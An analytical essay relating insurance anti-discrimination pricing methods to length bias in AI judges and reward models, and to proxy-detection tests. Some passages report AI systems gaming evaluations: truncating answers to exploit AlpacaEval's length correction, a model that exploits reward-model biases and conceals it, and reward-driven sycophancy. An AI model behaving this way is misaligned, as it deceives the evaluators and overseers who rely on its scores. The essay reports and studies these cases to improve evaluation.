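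With the weights P(d), the price can be read as the expected cost if someone could set a customer's characteristics to x without changing anything else, but only if no unrecorded factor affects both x and claims. For example, W might mean living near a motorway, and people who live there might drive more. Part of the charge of 10 would then be for mileage, and averaging over A would not reveal it. The method also allows a charge for W when A itself influences W. If diabetes is more common in one ethnic group and raises health costs, the discrimination-free price still includes a charge for diabetes. Lindholm and colleagues say that their definition is not meant to correct for historical injustice.

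In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) instead look for the smallest change to the probabilities behind a price that makes the price insensitive to small changes in the forbidden attribute. If there are several forbidden attributes, they solve the problem for each and combine the solutions. They also hold each customer's expected loss, given the permitted characteristics, at its original value. In the running example, that condition appears to leave prices equal to expected cost unchanged at 142 and 108, so the method would alter only the margin that an insurer adds for risk. It is therefore not a substitute for averaging over A.

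### A scoring model that averages over an unintended factor

By analogy, AI developers could train a model to score answers with the unintended factor as a separate input, then average over that input with the same weights for every answer. The easiest case is the order in which raters see two answers. If raters tend to favour the answer they read first, the developers can include the order as an input and average the scores the model gives each answer in first and second position. An answer's position cannot be inferred from its text, and any answer could have appeared in either position, so the data contain every combination the formula requires.

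Length is much harder because the text reveals it completely. P(long | x) is then always 0 or 1, so the unaware score is the same as the score from a model with length as an extra input. Averaging over length fails too, because the developers would need the score of a 600-word text labelled "short", a combination that doesn't occur, like the man from the girls' college. A network might also use the length of the text instead of the label, and the average would then still contain the full reward for length.

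To make the method work, the developers could have people or another model rewrite each answer at several lengths with the same content. Then x is the content, d is the length, and neither determines the other. They would still have to decide whether to remove all of the length effect. A law can forbid the use of race even where race predicts claims, but a mathematical proof may deserve a high score partly because it is long enough to include every step. Averaging removes that deserved part of the effect too.

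The averaging gives the developers a corrected scoring model, but it does not show whether the old one followed length. To measure that, they would estimate m(x, d) from the raters' choices among the rewritten answers, then calculate the distance between the old model's scores and the nearest acceptable ones.

Even a large distance describes only the scoring model. A chatbot that learned to pad its answers under the old scores will keep padding them until the developers retrain it. The new scores could also reward another feature that nobody has thought to average over.

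## Correcting an AI judge's preference for long answers

Having people compare chatbots is slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, which reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. Such judges tend to favour the longer answer. In 2024 researchers used a regression to correct a popular ranking for this preference. Their method works much like the insurance control test, though they took it from the statistics of cause and effect and do not mention insurance.

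### The corrected win rate

The ranking, AlpacaEval, uses 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval randomized the order of the two answers but did not adjust for length, because human raters had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Once developers began competing for places in the ranking, they could gain a lot by making their models' answers longer.

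Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the evaluated model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−u), turns any number u into a probability, and 0 into 50%. For an evaluated model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the terms are:

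- Model: θₘ − θ_b, the difference in general strength, which is the same for every instruction.
- Length: φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s), where s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so padding an answer that is already much longer has little further effect. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the verdicts on this model.
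- Instruction: (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, where γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The ψ values allow for models that do relatively well or badly on difficult instructions.

If the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero. The corrected win rate therefore leaves it out:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ) over all instructions

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, φ is 1 and the instruction term is 0. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the judge prefers the model's answer with probability logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model is weaker than the baseline and was preferred only because its answer was longer.

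After the correction, a model could gain much less by padding its answers. When the researchers told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its uncorrected win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. The corrected rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction also moved a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places in the ranking.

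The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, measured a correlation of 0.92 for the corrected ranking on 20 leading models, which may be harder to rank because they are closer in strength.

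The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers would lose and the others would win, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal lengths. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The penalty reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, which is more than three times the raw rate.

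### How closely this matches the insurance tests

| | Insurance | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Claims in the FTC study, prices in the Illinois audit | The judge's verdict |
| Forbidden attribute | Race, often inferred | Difference in length, counted exactly |
| Suspect variable | Credit score or local risk | Which model wrote the answer |
| Other controls | Age, type of car, location | Difficulty of the instruction |
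| Correction | The same value of race for every customer | A length difference of zero for every pair |

If the regression leaves out length, its estimate of the model's quality includes any advantage the model gets from giving long answers. In the same way, leaving out A raised the coefficient on W from 10 to 34 for the invented insurer. Setting the length difference to zero corresponds to entering the average of A for every customer, as in the linear version of the discrimination-free price.

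The judge's verdict corresponds to the insurance price, and answer length to the forbidden attribute. A regression on verdicts, unlike the control test on finished prices in Colorado's draft, can detect the forbidden attribute's effect because the judge can respond to length directly.

The analogy with insurance is weaker for what the correction removes. Unlike a customer's postcode, which does not determine the customer's race, a model determines the length of its own answers. Some of that length may contribute to real quality, as a rating variable can contribute to real risk, but the correction removes credit for useful length as well as for padding. Insurers can consult claims data, but AlpacaEval has only the judge's verdicts, which cannot be used to work out how long an answer should be.

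One way to test whether an AI judge overrates long answers is to compare its scores with human ones. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, subtracts the average human score from the average AI score for each text, then regresses the difference on length. In Kishore's simulated data, AI models and people rate 120 written requests from 0 to 5. The AI scores correlated at 0.88 with the human scores, but rose by 0.23 points more for each standard deviation of length. Kishore built this bias into the data, so the result shows that the test can find a bias that ordinary agreement checks miss, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in practice. The test also assumes that people give longer texts higher scores only when the texts deserve them.

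### A model that always writes more

The correction requires that each model sometimes write answers about as long as the baseline's, or shorter. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. If a model's answers are always longer, there is no data on how good they would be at the same length. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap.

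Suppose a model's answers are so much longer that the tanh in the formula is close to 1 on every instruction. The regression can then estimate only the sum of the model term and φ. If that sum is 0.6, a model term of −0.4 with φ = 1 fits the verdicts as well as a model term of 0.6 with φ = 0, but the corrected win rate is 40% in the first case and 65% in the second. The penalty on φ favours the second, so a model that pads every answer could avoid most of the correction.

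D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened to one of their own models, but they did not test it. After training, the model's answers were on average 1,883 characters longer and its corrected win rate was 7 points higher, which seemed too large a gain given its results on a benchmark with known correct answers. They propose prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers, so that the regression can compare its answers at different lengths.

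The padding experiment shows that prompts can change length enough for this to work. But a prompt may change quality too. When the baseline was told to be concise, its corrected win rate was still only 41.9%. This could be because the correction left some length bias in place or because the concise answers omitted something useful.

### Style controls in public rankings

Human voters also respond to style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four style features to the regression behind that ranking: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divided the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. Length had the largest effect of the four. After the correction,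 the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

This weakens the evidence for length-controlled AlpacaEval, since its correlation of 0.98 is with human votes that length had influenced. A better check is to correct both the human votes and the AI judge's verdicts. Li, Chiang and colleagues did this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts with an AI judge. The benchmark's rank correlation with style-controlled human votes was 0.95 before they corrected the judge's verdicts and 0.99 afterwards. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its corrected score from 41.7 to 39.8.

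The same experiment suggests that a style correction can deduct too much for formatting. A version of Llama told to use more formatting scored about the same as the ordinary version before the correction, but almost 7 points lower than the ordinary version after it. The instruction may instead have made the answers worse.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Each extension covers only features that somebody has thought of. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also warn that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning, and they hoped to run randomized trials.

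An apparent preference for long answers can reflect other style features that those answers share. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from medical professionals who compared AI answers to questions they had asked. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the rest, a statistically significant difference. In a regression that included each model's strength and five style features, bold text raised an answer's chances of being preferred and lists lowered them, but length no longer had a statistically significant effect.

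Wu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that length does not meaningfully contribute once the other factors are included. The confidence interval for length ran from −0.07 to 0.32, and the estimate for bold text was 0.63, so length could still matter about half as much as bold text. An equivalence test with a strict tolerance would return "insufficient information". The ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after the correction, though the top-ranked model afterwards differs between the paper's text and its supplementary table.

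### Features that nobody named beforehand

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for influences on AI judges without starting from a list. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers and had three judges choose between them: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The search had four steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
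2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few of 32 features.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, based on the five pairs in which it is strongest.
4. Check on 100 other pairs whether a second model, given only the description, can tell which answer has more of the feature.

Eighteen of the 32 features passed the check. The researchers then estimated how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length and the other features constant. All three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over those that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while human raters tended to prefer the latter. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than the site's users about self-help measures such as surveillance or lawsuits.

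Unlike a regulator looking for the effects of race, the researchers had no forbidden attribute to start from. Their search finds differences between AI and human preferences, and someone has to decide which are faults. For example, an AI judge may be right to be more careful than Reddit users about lawsuits.

The readable features also explain only part of the judges' behaviour. They scored 0.61 to 0.66 at predicting the verdicts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained to predict the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of those 32 features had a description that passed the check, so much of what influences these judges has yet to be identified.

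### Editing one feature at a time

Regressions on existing answers can always miss a feature that is correlated with length. A more direct test is to change only one feature of an answer and measure how the score changes. Edits also create overlap in length between models, because an editor can shorten the answers of a model that never writes short ones. Researchers have mostly used such edits on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

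But an AI editor changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with film reviews. It added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the opening vowel affected a reward model's scores, which it should not. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the errors unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero.

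The double rewrite showed a much smaller effect of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. Their method assumes that the editor's side effects are the same in both directions. This is plausible for typing errors but less so for length, because lengthening a text tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove some.

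Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a correct answer stays correct at any length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a model expand correct solutions to school problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They measured how often five reward models preferred each version to a wrong answer. This resembles a conditional parity test, with correctness in place of risk. All five models treated the two versions differently. An older one favoured the long solutions, but several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalized them. A correction that assumed every reward model favours long answers would make these newer models worse.

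*BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts reward models for several features and reports that the most useful adjustments differ between datasets and between models.

Edits can also test features that an AI has proposed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model study answers and their scores and suggest features that might raise the score. Other models edited each feature into and out of a set of answers. The researchers kept features that the reward model favoured and an AI judge disliked, asked for variations on the most promising ones, and repeated the process. Of 17 final candidates, 10 held up on new data. One was triple spaces between words, which the search found by starting from a single typing error in its first batch of answers. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers with details about events that never happened, although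 the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

This search can't find a bias that the judge shares, such as a preference for long answers. Having people rate a sample of the edited pairs would help, at least where they don't have the same preference.

Developers can use the results to retrain a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) edited a suspect feature into the worse answer of each pair, left the better answer unchanged, and trained three reward models on the new pairs. All three did better on two tests of bias, and their general accuracy mostly held up.

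### From the score to the model trained on it

These tests examine the judge or the reward model. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a chatbot trained on its scores. It can carry over, however. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard training made a chatbot more helpful but also made its answers vary more with irrelevant demographic details in the prompt, partly because the reward model reacted to those details. Tests in which the chatbot chose between fixed options missed some of these failures, which appeared only when it wrote freely.

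Even a model's answers may not be enough to identify what it pursues. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this, released so that others could practise detecting such an objective. Suppose that one chatbot pads its answers out of habit and another pads them because it has learned to produce whatever the judge rewards. If their answers are identical, their corrected win rates are too. The difference would appear only if the judge began to prefer short answers and the second chatbot learned of this and stopped padding.

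## Asking whether an admissions model predicts race better than success

A model that a university trains to predict which applicants will succeed may be better at predicting which applicants are white. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes testing for this by comparing how well the model's scores predict success with how well they predict race. The tester needs only the scores and a record of each applicant's race and success.

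### Discriminant validity

The idea comes from psychology. A depression questionnaire has discriminant validity if it doesn't measure something else instead, such as anxiety. People often have both conditions, so some correlation with anxiety is unavoidable. Psychologists therefore ask whether the questionnaire predicts depression better than it predicts anxiety. They have usually compared the two correlations, with no agreed rule for how large the difference should be. Coston turns this comparison into a statistical test.

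The tester chooses an impermissible outcome, such as race, and one or more permitted outcomes, such as grades. All are yes-or-no variables. The procedure has three steps:

1. Rescale the scores separately for each outcome, using the formula P(outcome) = 1 / (1 + e^(A × score + B)). The tester fits A and B on separate data. A score of 0.6 might become a 55% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white.
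2. Calculate the loss, or prediction error, for each person and outcome. Log loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A 95% prediction costs 0.05 if it is right and 3.0 if it is wrong.
3. Test whether the loss on the impermissible outcome is higher. With one permitted outcome, the test compares the two losses person by person. With several, it ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest and checks whether the average rank of the impermissible outcome is higher than chance. For three permitted outcomes, chance is 2.5.

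As in equivalence testing, the test starts from the assumption that the model fails, meaning that it predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permitted one. It is designed to pass such a model at most 5% of the time, so a pass is evidence of discriminant validity. A failure could mean that the model predicts race better, or that the sample was too small to show otherwise, so Coston calls every failure inconclusive. That is too cautious when the p-value is close to 1, as in several of the results below, because the same test run in the opposite direction would then show a significantly lower loss on the impermissible outcome.

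### Three admissions models

Coston used records from the US Law School Admission Council to build a model like one an admissions office might use. It uses a student's admission test score and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. Two further models had the same inputs but used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict race (or gender) from the first network's internal representation, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail.

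The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The data record race only as white or non-white, and 93% of the sample is white. The table shows each outcome's correlation with the scores, then its AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

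| Outcome | Original model | Model trained against guessing race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.22 (AUC 0.63) | 0.16 (AUC 0.60) |
| Final grades | 0.27 (AUC 0.65) | 0.21 (AUC 0.62) |
| Bar exam | 0.29 (AUC 0.76) | 0.14 (AUC 0.65) |
| Race | 0.39 (AUC 0.89) | 0.10 (AUC 0.64) |
| Gender | 0.00 (AUC 0.50) | −0.01 (AUC 0.49) |

All three models passed the test for gender. In the original model, gender had the highest loss of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the lowest for 2.4%. None passed for race, where the p-values were close to 1.

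The race-adversarial model's scores correlate less with race than with any permitted outcome, so a tester who compared correlations would probably have approved it. Coston correctly objects that correlations can reflect base rates, meaning how common each outcome is. A score can't correlate strongly with an outcome that nearly everyone shares unless it separates the few exceptions very well. The AUC doesn't depend on base rates, and by that measure the model predicts race slightly better than it predicts grades.

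### Scores for the risk of re-arrest

The second case is COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Earlier research had found that such predictions rely heavily on age and prior offences, so Coston tested whether the score predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts being under 25. COMPAS did not pass this test, with a p-value close to 1. Coston also trained a model on the same data, with age among its inputs, and it did not pass either.

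For race, the p-value was 0.0255. Coston halved the usual 5% threshold to 2.5% because this was the second test on the same score, so the result was slightly above the threshold. One of the paper's appendices lists this comparison as a clear pass, and another lists it as a failure.

Coston uses the case mainly to show the test's limits. Police don't detect every crime, and they arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour. A score could therefore pass the test by predicting arrests well, even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts would use the score for them too. Testing several impermissible outcomes makes each test harder to pass, though a better procedure might avoid this.

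### The loss of a score with no information

The test has a more basic problem with base rates. Suppose an admissions model gives random scores. Rescaling them for race produces a prediction of 93% white for everyone, because that is the best available guess. The average log loss is then:

−(0.93 × ln 0.93 + 0.07 × ln 0.07) ≈ 0.25

For predicting whether grades are above the median, the best guess is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. The gap of 0.44 makes the random scores appear to predict race much better than they predict grades, although they predict neither.

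Coston says separate rescaling prevents this, and supports the claim with an experiment. Without rescaling, the original model's loss on race was 0.03 higher than its loss on first-year grades, and the model passed. With rescaling, its loss on race was 0.50 lower than its loss on grades, and the model failed. According to an appendix, the pass was an artefact of base rates, and rescaling removed that artefact.

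This is half right. The model's raw scores predict an evenly split outcome, so without rescaling they have a large loss on race simply because they don't reflect that most students are white. Rescaling adds that information, but the resulting drop in loss then counts as evidence that the model predicts race. Random scores would have produced about 0.44 of the 0.50 gap. Changing the loss function doesn't fix this. With the Brier score, which squares the errors, random scores would produce about 0.18 of the reported 0.19 gap.

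The problem is even clearer in Coston's result for family income, where the original model also failed. The impermissible outcome was being in the top income category. The model's AUC was 0.54 for income, compared with 0.65 for final grades, yet its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of people. About 8% of applicants were in the top category, so a constant prediction of 8% would also have had the lower loss for about 92% of people. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the model from this failure.

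Base rates can also produce a pass. The published figures imply that about 90% of students passed the bar exam and that the larger gender group made up about 57% of the sample. If the model's scores were random, bar passage would have the lowest loss for most people, which would push the other outcomes down the ranking. Gender would get an average rank of about 2.8, above the 2.5 expected by chance, and would clearly pass in a sample of several thousand. The conclusion about gender is still sound, because comparing gender with first-year grades alone gave the same result, and gender and first-year grades are both split fairly evenly.

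### Loss relative to a baseline

A fairer comparison would divide each loss by the loss from predicting the base rate for everyone. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) calls this ratio normalized entropy and recommends it for comparing predictions of outcomes with different base rates. A ratio of 1 means the scores predict no better than the base rate. The scaled Brier score makes a similar correction. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a model with no information.

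The original admissions model would still fail the test for race. Its correlation of 0.22 with first-year grades suggests a log loss of about 0.67 on that outcome, only 3% below the baseline of 0.69. Subtracting the gap of 0.50 gives a loss on race of about 0.17, roughly a third below the baseline of 0.25. Coston's main finding therefore holds after the correction, and the AUC of 0.89 supports it.

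The verdict on the race-adversarial model may not hold under other measures. The scaled Brier score is roughly the square of the correlation, which gives 1% for race and 3% for first-year grades, so the model would pass that comparison. But this measure still penalizes lopsided outcomes to some extent. Rough estimates of the improvement in log loss are 2% to 3% for race and about 2% for first-year grades, which are too close to show which is larger. Adversarial training removed most of the information about race, but it is unclear whether the model still has more information about race than about success.

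COMPAS's failure on the test for age is also doubtful. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the defendants were under 25, so random scores would have a loss of about 0.50 on age and 0.69 on re-arrest. That gap of 0.19 is larger than the gap of 0.14 that Coston measured for COMPAS, so COMPAS improved on random scores by more for re-arrest than for age. The score still identifies young defendants about as well as it identifies those who will be re-arrested, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.70. But the test's p-value makes the evidence against COMPAS look much stronger than it is.

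### What the scores predict and what they depend on

Even with corrected base rates, the test measures correlation, not dependence. The invented insurer charged 142 or 108 when it let W stand in for the forbidden attribute A, and 130 or 120 when it averaged over A. Rescaling either pair of prices to predict A gives the same two probabilities, 80% and 20%, because each pair reveals only W. The test would therefore give the same result for both pairs, although the insurer used W as a proxy for A only in the first.

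A sound model can also fail the test. Grades depend on illness, motivation and luck, so even the best prediction of them may be poor. Race doesn't change from one exam to the next, so if the legitimate predictors of grades happen to differ strongly by race, an ideal model could predict race better than success. Coston recommends that developers respond to a failure by reconsidering the outcome, the data and whether prediction suits the task, rather than adjusting the model until it passes.

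Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested for dependence by giving language models pairs of equally qualified job applicants whose résumés signalled different races or genders. A valid screener should decline to choose between them. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined in 98% of cases and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Base rates don't affect this test, but a screener that never chose anyone would get a perfect score, so the researchers also measured how often models picked the better applicant when qualifications differed. Llama 3.3 70B declined in 96% of the equal pairs but picked the better applicant in only 72% of the unequal ones, and most of its errors were refusals to choose.

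### Correctness against length or agreement

No published study appears to have applied Coston's test to a reward model, but adapting it would be fairly simple. The permitted outcome would be correctness, as judged by experts, and the impermissible one could be length or agreement with what the user already believes. *ARCHER* (2026) already calculates the AUC of several reward scores as predictors of whether a final answer is correct. The other half of the comparison would be the AUC of the same scores as predictors of length or agreement. Unlike the length correction in AlpacaEval, this test would evaluate the existing scores without improving them.

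Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 5 on another. Developers should test pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in random order, and measure how well the difference in scores predicts which answer is correct and how well it predicts which is longer. Each outcome then has a base rate of 50%, so the no-information loss is 0.69 for both, which avoids the problem with the admissions data.

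The test also needs enough pairs in which the user is wrong. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one answer agrees with a belief the user has stated and the other contradicts it. If the user is right in 900 of them, a reward model that always prefers agreement will choose the correct answer 90% of the time. Only the other 100 pairs can show whether it prefers agreement or correctness. If the user is right in only half of the pairs, the same reward model will choose correctly 50% of the time, so its preference for agreement is easy to detect.

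Each answer therefore needs two labels, one for whether it is correct and one for whether it agrees with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) labels answers to simple arithmetic questions this way. Agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 6 is correct, while agreeing with one who believes it is 5 is sycophancy. For length, the developers would need pairs in which the shorter answer is correct, which they could get by adding long incorrect answers to the school mathematics problems that Fein and colleagues used.

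The correctness labels must come from experts or an answer key, since ordinary preference labels may already contain the proxy. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in one part of a popular benchmark for reward models, length and formatting were the main features that distinguished the rejected answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features at once, so developers would also have to repeat the test for each feature they suspect.

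A reward model that passes Coston's test can still make a chatbot more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that when training pushes only weakly towards high scores, sycophancy increases if agreeing with false beliefs scores higher on average than correcting them. Under stronger training, a few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if correction scores higher on average. Coston's test compares losses across the whole sample, so it could easily miss those few answers. Developers should also look separately at prompts where the user is wrong, especially at the highest-scoring answers to them.

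## Looking for proxies inside the model

The tests described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. An auditor who can see how a model computes its answer can also examine the intermediate steps to check whether any of them acts as a proxy for the forbidden attribute. This is fairly easy for a short formula but much harder for a large neural network, and researchers have mostly practised on models in which they deliberately introduced the fault.

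### Two conditions for proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program and look at its intermediate results. By their definition, a program uses a proxy if one of these results meets two conditions:

- **Association:** the result predicts the forbidden attribute, and the attribute predicts the result.
- **Influence:** changing the result while holding everything else fixed can change the output.

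The paper's main example is a bank that knows each person's zip code and interest in borrowing. Suppose the bank serves four zip codes of equal size. Two have only white residents, two have only Black residents, and half the people in each zip code want a loan. The table compares four rules for offering loans, the first three based on the paper's examples. Association runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). Influence is the chance that the decision changes if the program swaps in the intermediate result of a randomly chosen person.

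| Who gets an offer | Offer rate, white and Black | Intermediate result | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the white zip codes | 100%, 0% | Lives in a white zip code | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone in the suburbs, which are one white and one Black zip code | 50%, 50% | Lives in a suburb | 0 | 0.5 |
| People who want a loan in white zip codes, and people who don't in Black ones | 50%, 50% | Lives in a white zip code | 1 | 0.5 |
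| Everyone who wants a loan; the program also computes the result in the next column but never uses it | 50%, 50% | Lives in a white zip code | 1 | 0 |

The last three rules have identical offer rates, but only the third rule uses a proxy for race. Its offers to Black residents who will probably turn them down mask this. An auditor would wrongly condemn the fourth rule by checking only for association, or the second by checking only for influence.

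If association had to run in only one direction, checking both conditions on the zip code would not be enough. Under the suburban rule, the zip code predicts race perfectly and affects the decision. But the rule uses the zip code only to determine whether someone lives in a suburb, and race does not predict that.

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet all four requirements they consider natural. Two of these are that the verdict should not change when race is replaced with a perfect predictor of race, or when an input the model ignores is added. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so two programs that always give the same answers can get different verdicts. If a programmer wrote the suburban rule as two separate checks, one for each zip code, the check for the white suburb would have an association of 0.21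 with race and an influence of 0.31.

Real proxies are rarely perfect, so the auditor sets a minimum for each number. The search then checks every expression in the program. Datta and colleagues prove that it reports all the expressions that exceed both minimums and no others. This guarantee covers only single expressions, so the search can miss a proxy that is spread over many expressions with little influence each.

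In one test, researchers removed gender from the records of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a bank might do to decide on loans. The search flagged the tree's first question, which was about relationship status, because the possible answers included "husband" and "wife". In a set of Japanese credit applications, the search found that joblessness was a weak proxy for gender. A lender could defend using joblessness because it affects a borrower's ability to repay, but under the definition, people have to judge whether that justifies its use.

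### Parts of a weighted sum

A linear regression is a weighted sum, and nothing in the formula says which terms belong together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore count any portion of the sum as a possible proxy:

model: Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

part: P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

A part's association is its squared correlation with the forbidden attribute. Its influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ), the variance of the part divided by the variance of the model's output.

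This definition detects proxy use by the invented insurer that used V as a second proxy to equalize its average prices. Its full price, 91 + 34W + 34V, has no correlation with A. But the part 34W has an association of 0.36 with A and, if W and V are unrelated within each group, an influence of 0.78 on the price.

Like Coston's test, however, the definition cannot distinguish the unaware price from the discrimination-free price, because both have an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1. The two conditions show that something correlated with A affects the price, but claims data are still needed to determine whether part of W's weight is due to A, which is what matters under Prince and Schwarcz's legal definition.

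Each α can be any fraction, so nobody can check all the parts one by one. Yeom and colleagues represent each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. The smaller the angle between two arrows, the higher the correlation between the variables. Parts with enough association have arrows inside a cone around the forbidden attribute's arrow or a cone around its opposite, and Yeom and colleagues search both cones for the longest of these arrows.

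An exact search would settle whether a proxy exists, but it requires finding the longest arrow, and standard methods can fail at this. The approximate search replaces the length with a simpler quantity that is never smaller, which makes the problem quick to solve. If this overestimate is below the minimum influence, the model contains no proxy; otherwise it may or may not contain one.

The researchers tried both searches on the Strategic Subject List, a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the police model, so they fitted their own regression to the scores of 290,085 people, using the same eight inputs. The table shows the most influential proxies for race that they found.

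| Minimum association | Influence, exact search | Influence, approximate search | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.882 | 0.848 | 1.693 |
| 0.03 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.382 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.0080 | 0.0270 |

In the last row, the exact search stopped early because of a numerical problem, and the approximate search found a stronger proxy. The exact method's guarantee failed here, but the upper limit still held. Under that limit, no part of this regression whose correlation with race is at least about 0.22 (an association of 0.05) accounts for more than 2.7% of the variance in scores. But the limit applies to the researchers' copy, which explained only about 80% of the variation in the police scores.

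They found much stronger proxies in a regression that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 social and economic variables. The highest association between any single variable and racial makeup was 0.73. A combination of 58 variables reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked variables one at a time would have missed this combination, which was the strongest proxy.

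Another part had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied far more than the model's output, which is possible because other terms cancel most of it. In a sum such as 50X₁ − 50X₂, where X₂ is nearly a copy of X₁, each term can look like a powerful proxy although hardly any of it reaches the output. A high influence score is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that race moves the predictions by that much.

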